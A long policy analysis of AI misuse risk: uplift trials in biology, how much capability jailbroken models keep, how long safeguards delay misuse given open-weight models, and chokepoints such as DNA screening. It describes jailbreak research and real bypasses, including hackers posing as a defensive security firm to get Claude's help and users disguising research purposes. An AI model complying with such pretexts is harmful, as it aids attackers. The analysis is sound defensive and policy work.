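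For an attacker to do harm with a model's help, the model has to comply and give an accurate answer. The attacker then has to understand the answer well enough to follow it and have the materials and practical skill to carry it out, and the attack has to work. How much help with one step raises the chance of harm therefore depends on how likely the other steps are to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 10% chance of writing a workable plan and a 5% chance of carrying one out, so their overall chance of success is 0.5%. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 40% makes success four times as likely, but the overall chance is still only 2%.

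The path from a jailbroken answer to harm is shorter in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can carry out many of the steps itself and the attacker has no laboratory materials to buy. In biology, a person still has to do the bench work. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more someone can do with a model's help than with other available means, and most of their experiments on it have been in biology.

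### Whether jailbreaking spoils the answers

Checking whether a jailbroken model's advice on weapons is correct would itself be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. Accuracy fell consistently, by as much as 92% in mathematics, a loss they called the jailbreak tax. If losses that large were typical, jailbroken models would give poor advice.

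AISI, however, found that its own jailbreaks left answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the difference. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7% when set to reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set. Better models can evidently handle a convoluted prompt and still answer the question.

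The choice of jailbreak also matters. An automated attack developed at AISI lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. The same attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate that result, but Zhu and colleagues tested the classifier alone, without the account bans that might have stopped a real attacker.

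They advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model much less capable. That seems right for questions of fact, but the evidence on long practical work is mixed. Performance fell by an average of 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning, 12.0% on the one that needed the least, and 40% in a preliminary test of a many-step task. But the best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced its cyber skills, and attackers will want the best jailbreak, not an average one. The scores may also slightly overstate what jailbroken models can do for an attacker, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the most accurate, which an attacker who doesn't know the answers can't do.

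A skilled attacker can therefore probably get almost as much help from a guarded model as from an unguarded one, so experiments with unguarded models are a fair guide to how much a good jailbreak helps.

### What novices can do on paper

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in probability is smaller than that ratio suggests. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three of the model users would have. AISI's Trends Report gives the odds ratio but not the success rates.

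AISI graded protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant something essential was missing. Its staff carried out a selection of model-written protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. The non-experts did not have to carry out their own protocols, so their results are evidence that a novice can get a sound plan from a model, but not that the novice could carry it out.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found something similar with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. The novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Using models raised their accuracy a little over threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is again a ratio of odds. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices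 with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

In one long virology task, models gave participants no advantage, and those without models scored slightly higher. Every participant received the key scientific paper at the start, so the result suggests that much of a model's value in other tasks lay in finding the right information. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

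Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the novices with access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. But most of the tasks were test questions about biology rather than requests for a weapon, so novices may have avoided difficulty by asking questions that the models had no reason to refuse. The figure is better evidence that mid-2025 safeguards allowed answers to many sensitive biology questions than that most novices can jailbreak a model.

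Anthropic has run its own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory study had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Laboratory work may differ from planning, or eight people may be too few to reveal an effect.

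### What novices can do in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the work, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

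The trial centered on three successive tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants who used them had roughly the same help a successful jailbreaker would get. Four participants with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. The difference could easily be due to chance.

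AI models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a considerable benefit, but probably not with the fourfold gains in the planning studies.

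The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. The designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, which might make a reassuring result look suspect, but the researchers registered the design in advance, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used a model.

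AISI reports more worrying results from its own unpublished laboratory studies. Novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures for a comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded without it. The link between use and success may also arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell task and did not find it.

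### Why planning and laboratory results differ

The planning studies and Active Site's trial both used models from about mid-2025, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the gap. However, participants in the planning studies had different tasks from participants in the trial.

| Study | Task | Internet only | Internet and models | What success required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Writing laboratory instructions | – | 4.7 times the odds | An accurate answer that the user can turn into a plan |
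| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | about 5% | over 17% | An accurate answer that the user recognises |
| Hong and colleagues | Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% | A usable answer and practical skill |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Usable answers and practical skill at every stage |

None of these studies tested whether people could obtain dangerous materials or whether an attack would work. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and ingredients and simplified some of the work. A real attacker would not have that help, but might have more than eight weeks.

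Many people thought the laboratory result confirmed that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing the work. The participants' opinions fit this view. Both groups called YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the people with models found them less helpful at the end than near the start.

But some of the failures were the models' fault. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They concentrated on the DNA task, which began with a decision that people could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having asked for the right materials. Many had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination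 and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received good advice, and had then done as well at the bench as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift today, but novices have not yet used the better advice at a bench.

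Jia, Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that governments shouldn't count on inexperience to protect them. The trial supports them in part, because more than half of the people without models taught themselves to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard. But more than nine in ten failed to finish all three tasks, even in a stocked laboratory, so inexperience still seems to stop most people for a couple of months.

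### Trials with newer models

None of the laboratory trials published by mid-November 2026 appears to have used a 2026 model. The closest evidence comes from a planning exercise that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a small number of novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus using either Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. People using Beam scored lower. The exercise tested whether releasing Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already offers, but not how much either model adds to an internet search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

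The delay is partly organisational. In a post for METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, one of the people behind the Active Site trial writes that the trial took four people more than a year, during which AI companies released four new frontier models. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as some well-known sets of biology test questions, so such studies are held back by a shortage of people who can run them rather than a shortage of money. He proposes a new round about every six months, with cheaper tests for each model in between.

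That schedule works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards when a trial has worrying results. METR acknowledges that it does not work for irreversible releases, including those of open-weight models. In those cases, the evidence would have to come before the release.

### Misuse that has come to light

Experiments can't show what attackers do with jailbroken models, and most public information about this comes from the companies whose safeguards failed. The best-known case is the Chinese hacking campaign in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul Weiss, summarising Anthropic's account, writes that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work on its own. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the automated work ranged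 from scouting targets to preparing stolen data for removal.

The percentage measures how the work was divided, not how much Claude added. Anthropic attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. Such a group could presumably have attacked some of the same targets with its own staff, but Claude probably let it attack more of them, faster. Both summaries take the percentage from Anthropic, which holds the records of what Claude did. The company had mixed incentives, since the episode reflected badly on its safeguards but well on its product and investigators.

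Even so, the campaign is evidence that in cybersecurity a bypassed safeguard can lead almost directly to a real attack. Anthropic made a stronger claim in September 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. It said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. If so, the uplift in this field extends well beyond governments.

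The claim accompanied Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biology. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users got round Claude's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In one case, researchers planned experiments that might help a dangerous bird flu virus spread among mammals, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

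Outsiders can't judge how serious these cases were. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic withheld the names, countries and pathogens, partly because it wasn't sure what the researchers intended. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who complained that the company keeps making claims nobody can verify. The complaint is fair for the biological cases, though publishing the names of scientists who may be innocent would be worse.

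Specialists differ in how worried they are, and about what. Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist, thinks the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk is fairly limited, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The greater concern in that analysis is models trained directly on genetic data. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told *The Guardian* that, for organisations with laboratories, AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. The same article in Digi24 mentions an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up how to make the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

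The biological cases involve trained people, whereas the largest trials tested novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong's result is therefore little reassurance about what a trained biologist could do with a jailbroken model. The public record is not a good guide to how often trained biologists jailbreak models, because it includes only people whom a company noticed.

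The case for strict measures is currently stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, judging by demonstrated harm. In biology, the case depends on how much newer models can help novices, how much any model can help experts, and how much weight to give a small chance of a very large disaster.

### What would settle the question

The most useful next study would repeat the Active Site trial with current models and more people. At the success rate of Hong's internet group, a trial would need, by a rough calculation, more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number, because more people would finish.

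A third group could show what safeguards contribute. The first group would have the internet, the second an unguarded model, and the third a model with its normal safeguards, which participants could try to get past. Safeguards might not react to harmless practice tasks, but a developer could use Nikolić's method and set them to block those tasks for the experiment. The safeguards would be adding little if the third group did as well as the second, but they would be working against novices if it did no better than the first, even if an expert at AISI could get past them.

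Trials with trained biologists would fill the largest gap. METR expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer supervision. Cybersecurity is easier to study because researchers can give unskilled people a jailbroken model and a realistic practice network, then test almost the whole path from question to damage. Companies could help by telling independent investigators what an attacker had tried before turning to the model, and where the attack would have stalled without it.

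Even a dramatic laboratory result would leave room for argument about the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently think much of the risk depends on other factors. But their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's estimates, so such evidence can narrow the dispute.

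The disagreement would narrow further if people committed in advance to how they would interpret results. METR wants AI companies to decide beforehand which results should trigger stronger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before they need them. After the 2025 trial, some readers saw proof that hands-on skill protects the public, while others concluded only that the models of that year weren't good enough.

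## How long safeguards delay misuse when attackers can change models

An AI company that strengthens its safeguards after a worrying trial protects only its own models. An attacker can wait for another company to release an equally capable model that is easier to misuse. Defenders of imperfect safeguards accept this but think the delay is valuable. They call it an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During that time, software companies can repair flaws, and governments can prepare for attacks they now know are possible.

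### Where the idea comes from

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which AI systems people build, and who gets them, becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses as well as bad ones. They urged governments to also work on adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm once a capability has spread.

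Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responded in a 2025 essay (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*) to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. She argued that although the best model each year costs more to train than the last, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast. A task that needs a top computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so in her view the number of people who can supply that help keeps growing, and stopping them all would take increasingly intrusive policing.

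Toner would instead make the most of the time before a capability spreads, which she counts from the moment defenders can clearly see it coming. Better forecasting gives them an earlier start, and limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, delay the date when everyone has the capability. She doesn't promise that the time will be enough, because several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking.

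AISI uses the same idea to explain why safeguards that its own testers can break are still worth building. It thinks it will be very difficult to ensure good defences on every system that reaches a dangerous level of capability, because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper. But strong defences on the most capable and most widely used systems can delay when misuse becomes easy and common.

This argument works only if the best-defended models remain more capable than any model that is easier to misuse. It also assumes that their safeguards hold for months. They can hold that long against people who can't develop a jailbreak themselves, provided that developers quickly fix the jailbreaks that circulate. AISI's experts, however, needed about seven hours to develop one. Against a government or a skilled criminal team, the safeguards may delay misuse no longer than its experts need to find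 a jailbreak.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous capability appears in a well-defended closed model at month 0, in a poorly defended closed model at month 2 and in an open-weight model at month 5. The first model's safeguards keep out ordinary attackers for 12 months, and the other two models' safeguards stop no one.

If a model appears in month *r* and its safeguards hold for *h* months, attackers can use it from month *r* + *h*. The buffer ends in the earliest such month across all models with the capability, because attackers need only one model. The table gives *r* + *h* for each model.

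| Scenario | First closed model | Second closed model | Open-weight model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 2 | 5 | 2 months |
| First model's safeguards hold twice as long | 24 | 2 | 5 | 2 months |
| Second developer matches the first | 12 | 14 | 5 | 5 months |
| The same, with open release three months later | 12 | 14 | 8 | 8 months |
| Second developer matches the first, but a lasting jailbreak for the first model circulates after a month | 1 | 14 | 5 | 1 month |

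The buffer is two months however strong the first model's safeguards are, and it would still be two months if the first developer never released its model. Bringing the second developer up to standard extends it to five months. After that, only a later open release or a slower spread of the capability can extend it further. Earlier warning also helps, as Toner says, by starting the buffer sooner. If the first developer discovered the capability in testing and told defenders three months before release, defenders would have three more months in every row.

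At first, the delay depends mostly on when the second model is released, and it may be shorter than two months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply in most fields, came out on 19 February 2026, two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. On a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, Gemini scores 156.6, Opus 155.3 and Codex 155.9, differences well within the margin of error. If Gemini was as easy to jailbreak in February as in July, perfect safeguards on the other two models would have caused a delay of two weeks for an attacker who needed no more than this level of general ability.

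In biology, where all four closed models resisted FAR.AI's random search, the open-weight model is more likely to end the buffer.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch's staff estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index based on them, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time.

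That test is lenient, and requiring the open-weight model's actual score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its own comparison of two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models on cybersecurity tasks. Its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded amateur to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The testers also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,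 which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that hadn't been the best available even when it was new.

The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. The tests differ, so this result may not mean that the gap has widened again.

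The joint British and American test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give an estimate of how many months K3 lags behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing ability alone.

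On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is to run an attacker's own code on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

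Other estimates vary more widely. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model passing a set score on one of 17 benchmarks and an open model passing the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights were released to the day a closed model with an equal score first went on public sale. He found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1 after only 64 days.

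| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, daily average from January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
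| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release date | 64 days |

### Why the lag in danger may be different

Open-weight models' measured lag behind closed models is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, which suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train on a public test's questions or close imitations of them, but can't easily do this when the questions are secret. The LessWrong analysis speculates that the lag is longer still on real work, because large closed developers get more feedback from business customers and concentrate less on benchmark scores. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there could make a model look worse than it is.

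The gap also seems wider on long tasks. In its December 2025 report, AISI found a lag of four months on a general index but up to eight on METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. This matters because a serious cyberattack is a long task that can fail at any step. A model can also have a good average score but lack a skill an attacker needs. K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, yet it couldn't complete the last stage of any exploit on ExploitBench.

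However, the UK institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker can also train a downloaded model further for a particular purpose.

All these figures measure how quickly open-weight developers caught up with earlier closed models, but someone planning defences needs to know how long they will take to match the newest ones. The UK institute warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. It also says the result doesn't support conclusions about other fields. None of these measures gives a separate lag for biology, where a buffer might matter most.

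Some attackers may still be unable to run a published model themselves. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, so most people would have to rent computing power, which is cheap. The UK institute estimates that a full attempt at its simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it tested. But a company that runs the model for customers could monitor them, if it chose to or the law required it. This might add a little protection after an open release, until an equally capable model can run on a laptop.

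### What defenders can do in a few months

Some repairs take much less time than a buffer of two to five months allows. Anthropic trained a new classifier and put Fable 5 back on sale within three weeks of the government's order. A software company can often fix a single flaw in days, and AI models can help find it. Getting every hospital and water company to install the fix takes longer, and Toner thinks changing how such organisations handle security could be extremely difficult.

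Laws take much longer than either buffer. New York's AI safety law passed the legislature in 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The American policy on DNA screening will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the president's order of May 2025. That is nearly six times as long as the longer buffer. Gleave estimates that even building good safeguards takes about a year. A careless developer that began building them when a competitor's model first showed a dangerous capability would finish long after an open-weight model had caught up.

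Governments therefore can't wait for a capability to appear before they start making laws about it. A buffer of a few months is useful to a regulator that already has legal powers and staff, or to a DNA supplier that already screens orders and needs only to update its list. A country with neither probably won't pass a law before the buffer ends. The law could still help with the next capability, since each new one starts its own buffer.

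### What the comparison implies for each policy

The example supports binding rules on safeguards more clearly than any other policy. The largest gain comes from the second developer, and the rules would have to apply before that developer's model became dangerous. They would do nothing about the open-weight model at month 5, and they would add less in biology, where closed models are already better defended.

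It might make sense to let a closed model's safeguard expire once an open-weight model can do the work it blocks, because the safeguard would then mainly inconvenience honest users. But many attackers use ordinary commercial products even when alternatives exist, and a developer that monitors its product can report them, so some protection would remain.

Withholding a single model achieves little if a competitor is about to release an equally capable one with weak safeguards. It achieves more if defenders can use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. In the example, two months of exclusive access before the public release would give defenders four months instead of two. A government that withheld every dangerous closed model would get the same five months as one that required good safeguards on all of them, but the public would lose the use of the models.

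The comparison gives developers who rely on layers of defence an easier target than permanent security, because the layers have to hold only until the capability is easy to get elsewhere. In the example, until the second developer improves, the first gains nothing by making its layers last longer than two months.

Better safeguards on closed models strengthen the case for delaying the release of the most capable open-weight models, because the period in which safeguards hold off misuse then ends with the open release.

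Developers already delay publishing the weights of some models after announcing them. @IT reports that the research firm RedMonk found these delays are growing, and that the reasons are shifting from safety checks to business. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1, though the delay for Kimi K3 was only eleven days. Delays made for commercial reasons could disappear when the market changes.

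Slowing the spread of capability would also lengthen the buffer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. It cites tighter American controls on renting advanced chips and new defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days, though the two figures are based on different indices.

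DNA screening depends least on how long safeguards delay misuse, since it works just as well after the capability has spread. It is one of the defences that governments are supposed to build during that delay. At the current pace, building it would take several times as long as the delay lasts, which is a good reason to pass a law requiring screening before anyone is sure that novices can use a model to make a virus.

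### Measurements that would change these conclusions

Testers could learn more by recording when models first complete a whole dangerous task than by comparing average scores. They could give every important new model the same realistic network attack and note when a well-defended closed model, a poorly defended one and an open-weight one first completed it reliably. If the open-weight model usually succeeded before the poorly defended closed one, a minimum standard for closed models would add nothing to the buffer. If open-weight models took two years to catch up, the standard could add far more than in the example. Biology would need a different test, such as a laboratory trial comparing novices using the best open-weight model with novices using the best closed one.

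The other large unknown is whether attackers change models. The example assumes that they move immediately to the easiest one. If many give up after a refusal, or never learn which model is weakest, then one company's safeguards protect the public for longer than the formula implies. AI companies could help answer this by comparing records of the people they have banned, with suitable privacy protections, to see how many later become a competitor's customers. These records would miss attackers who switch to an open-weight model on their own machines.

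## Whether other weapons have a step as easy to guard as DNA synthesis

DNA screening works whichever AI model an attacker has used, so it would help if other weapons had a similar chokepoint. A good chokepoint meets four tests: most routes to the harm pass through it, few enough suppliers control it that a government can check them all, a supplier can recognise misuse there, and the checks place little burden on honest customers.

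DNA synthesis does fairly well on all four criteria, because almost every engineered pathogen requires it, fairly few companies make gene-length pieces, known dangerous sequences can be recognised, and customer checks are cheap. The table gives rough judgements for the other weapons.

| Test | Chemical weapons: ingredients | Nuclear weapons: fissile material | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most routes pass through it | Partly, because ingredients vary | Yes | No single step |
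| Few suppliers | No, except for the most dangerous chemicals | Yes, mostly under state control | No |
| Misuse is recognisable | Sometimes | Nearly always | Often not |
| Checks cost honest users little | Only if the lists stay short | No, but there are few users | No |

### Chemical weapons

Governments have restricted the ingredients of chemical weapons for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts monitored chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 those with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in bulk. The schedules include many precursors, the ingredients used to make the weapons. Member countries declare relevant production and trade, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants. National laws also require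 licences and, for some chemicals, customer checks.

These controls are strongest for Schedule 1, because almost any private order for such a chemical is suspicious. Many of the other scheduled chemicals also go into ordinary products, and an order looks the same whoever places it, so a supplier often has to judge by the customer alone, whereas a DNA supplier can also learn something from the sequence. Armies used chlorine in the First World War, but it isn't on the schedules because water companies and manufacturers need so much of it. The treaty still bans its use as a weapon, but officials can't investigate every sale.

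The lists are also incomplete. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, estimates that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents fall outside current controls and may be similarly lethal. The advisers suggest using AI to identify the most worrying ones before anyone else does. That would help, but honest businesses may have to account for each chemical added to the lists.

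Checking the declarations is slow because nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries that submit them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, and OPCW staff have to type in the data. The advisers say the organisation therefore lacks the machine-readable records it needs to spot inconsistencies, such as one country's declared exports not matching another's imports. Even a perfect system of declarations wouldn't stop a sale the way a DNA supplier can by refusing an order.

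Attackers have historically also needed a lot of practical skill. The OPCW advisers think AI tools that plan chemical synthesis now reduce the skill needed, and that automated laboratories could reduce it further. Cloud laboratories run experiments that customers submit over the internet, so a customer might never buy or handle the ingredients. Monitoring purchases would therefore give officials incomplete information.

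Cloud laboratories could become useful checkpoints. A RAND study that the advisers cite identified only 15 organisations running them, and each can examine the request and the customer, as a DNA supplier does. The advisers want these companies to check their users and look for suspicious experiments. But these laboratories fail the first test, because an attacker can avoid them by working in an ordinary laboratory.

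### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the best chokepoint. Nobody can build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and governments guard the existing stocks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), based on workshops with nuclear security experts, identifies access to this material as the main obstacle for an attacker, ahead of hazardous knowledge. An international convention puts as little as two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium in its most sensitive category. Guarding the material does badly on the fourth test because it is expensive, but few organisations have a legitimate reason to hold any.

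A jailbroken model's answer about how nuclear weapons work therefore matters less than a comparable answer about pathogens. The Forum's members are AI companies, which benefit if people look for the danger outside AI, but the argument is much older than their products.

AI could still help someone obtain nuclear material. The experts worried that a model might work out a facility's weaknesses from scattered public documents, help plan a break-in, or write messages that deceive the staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public, which was safer when people had to request documents and collate them by hand. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than focusing on what models can do. AI developers are also poorly placed to judge the risk, because much of the information about site security is classified.

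The workshops covered theft and sabotage at civilian sites, not weapons design. A government that makes its own fissile material doesn't have to steal any, so guards don't stop it. Other countries rely on inspectors and satellites to detect such a programme, and AI might help hide it as well as find it.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattacker needs a computer, a connection and a way into the target, none of which requires a rare material. The many ways in include stolen passwords, deceived employees and thousands of software flaws. Misuse is also hard to recognise, because attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises AI companies to weigh a model's usefulness to defenders as well as to attackers. A check that stopped everyone from looking for flaws would leave more of them for attackers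 to use.

Without a chokepoint, defenders can try to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker Claude model.

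OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The company released its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to trusted defenders and started a project, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. In August it expanded a programme that puts its cyber models into security companies' products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). It then promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

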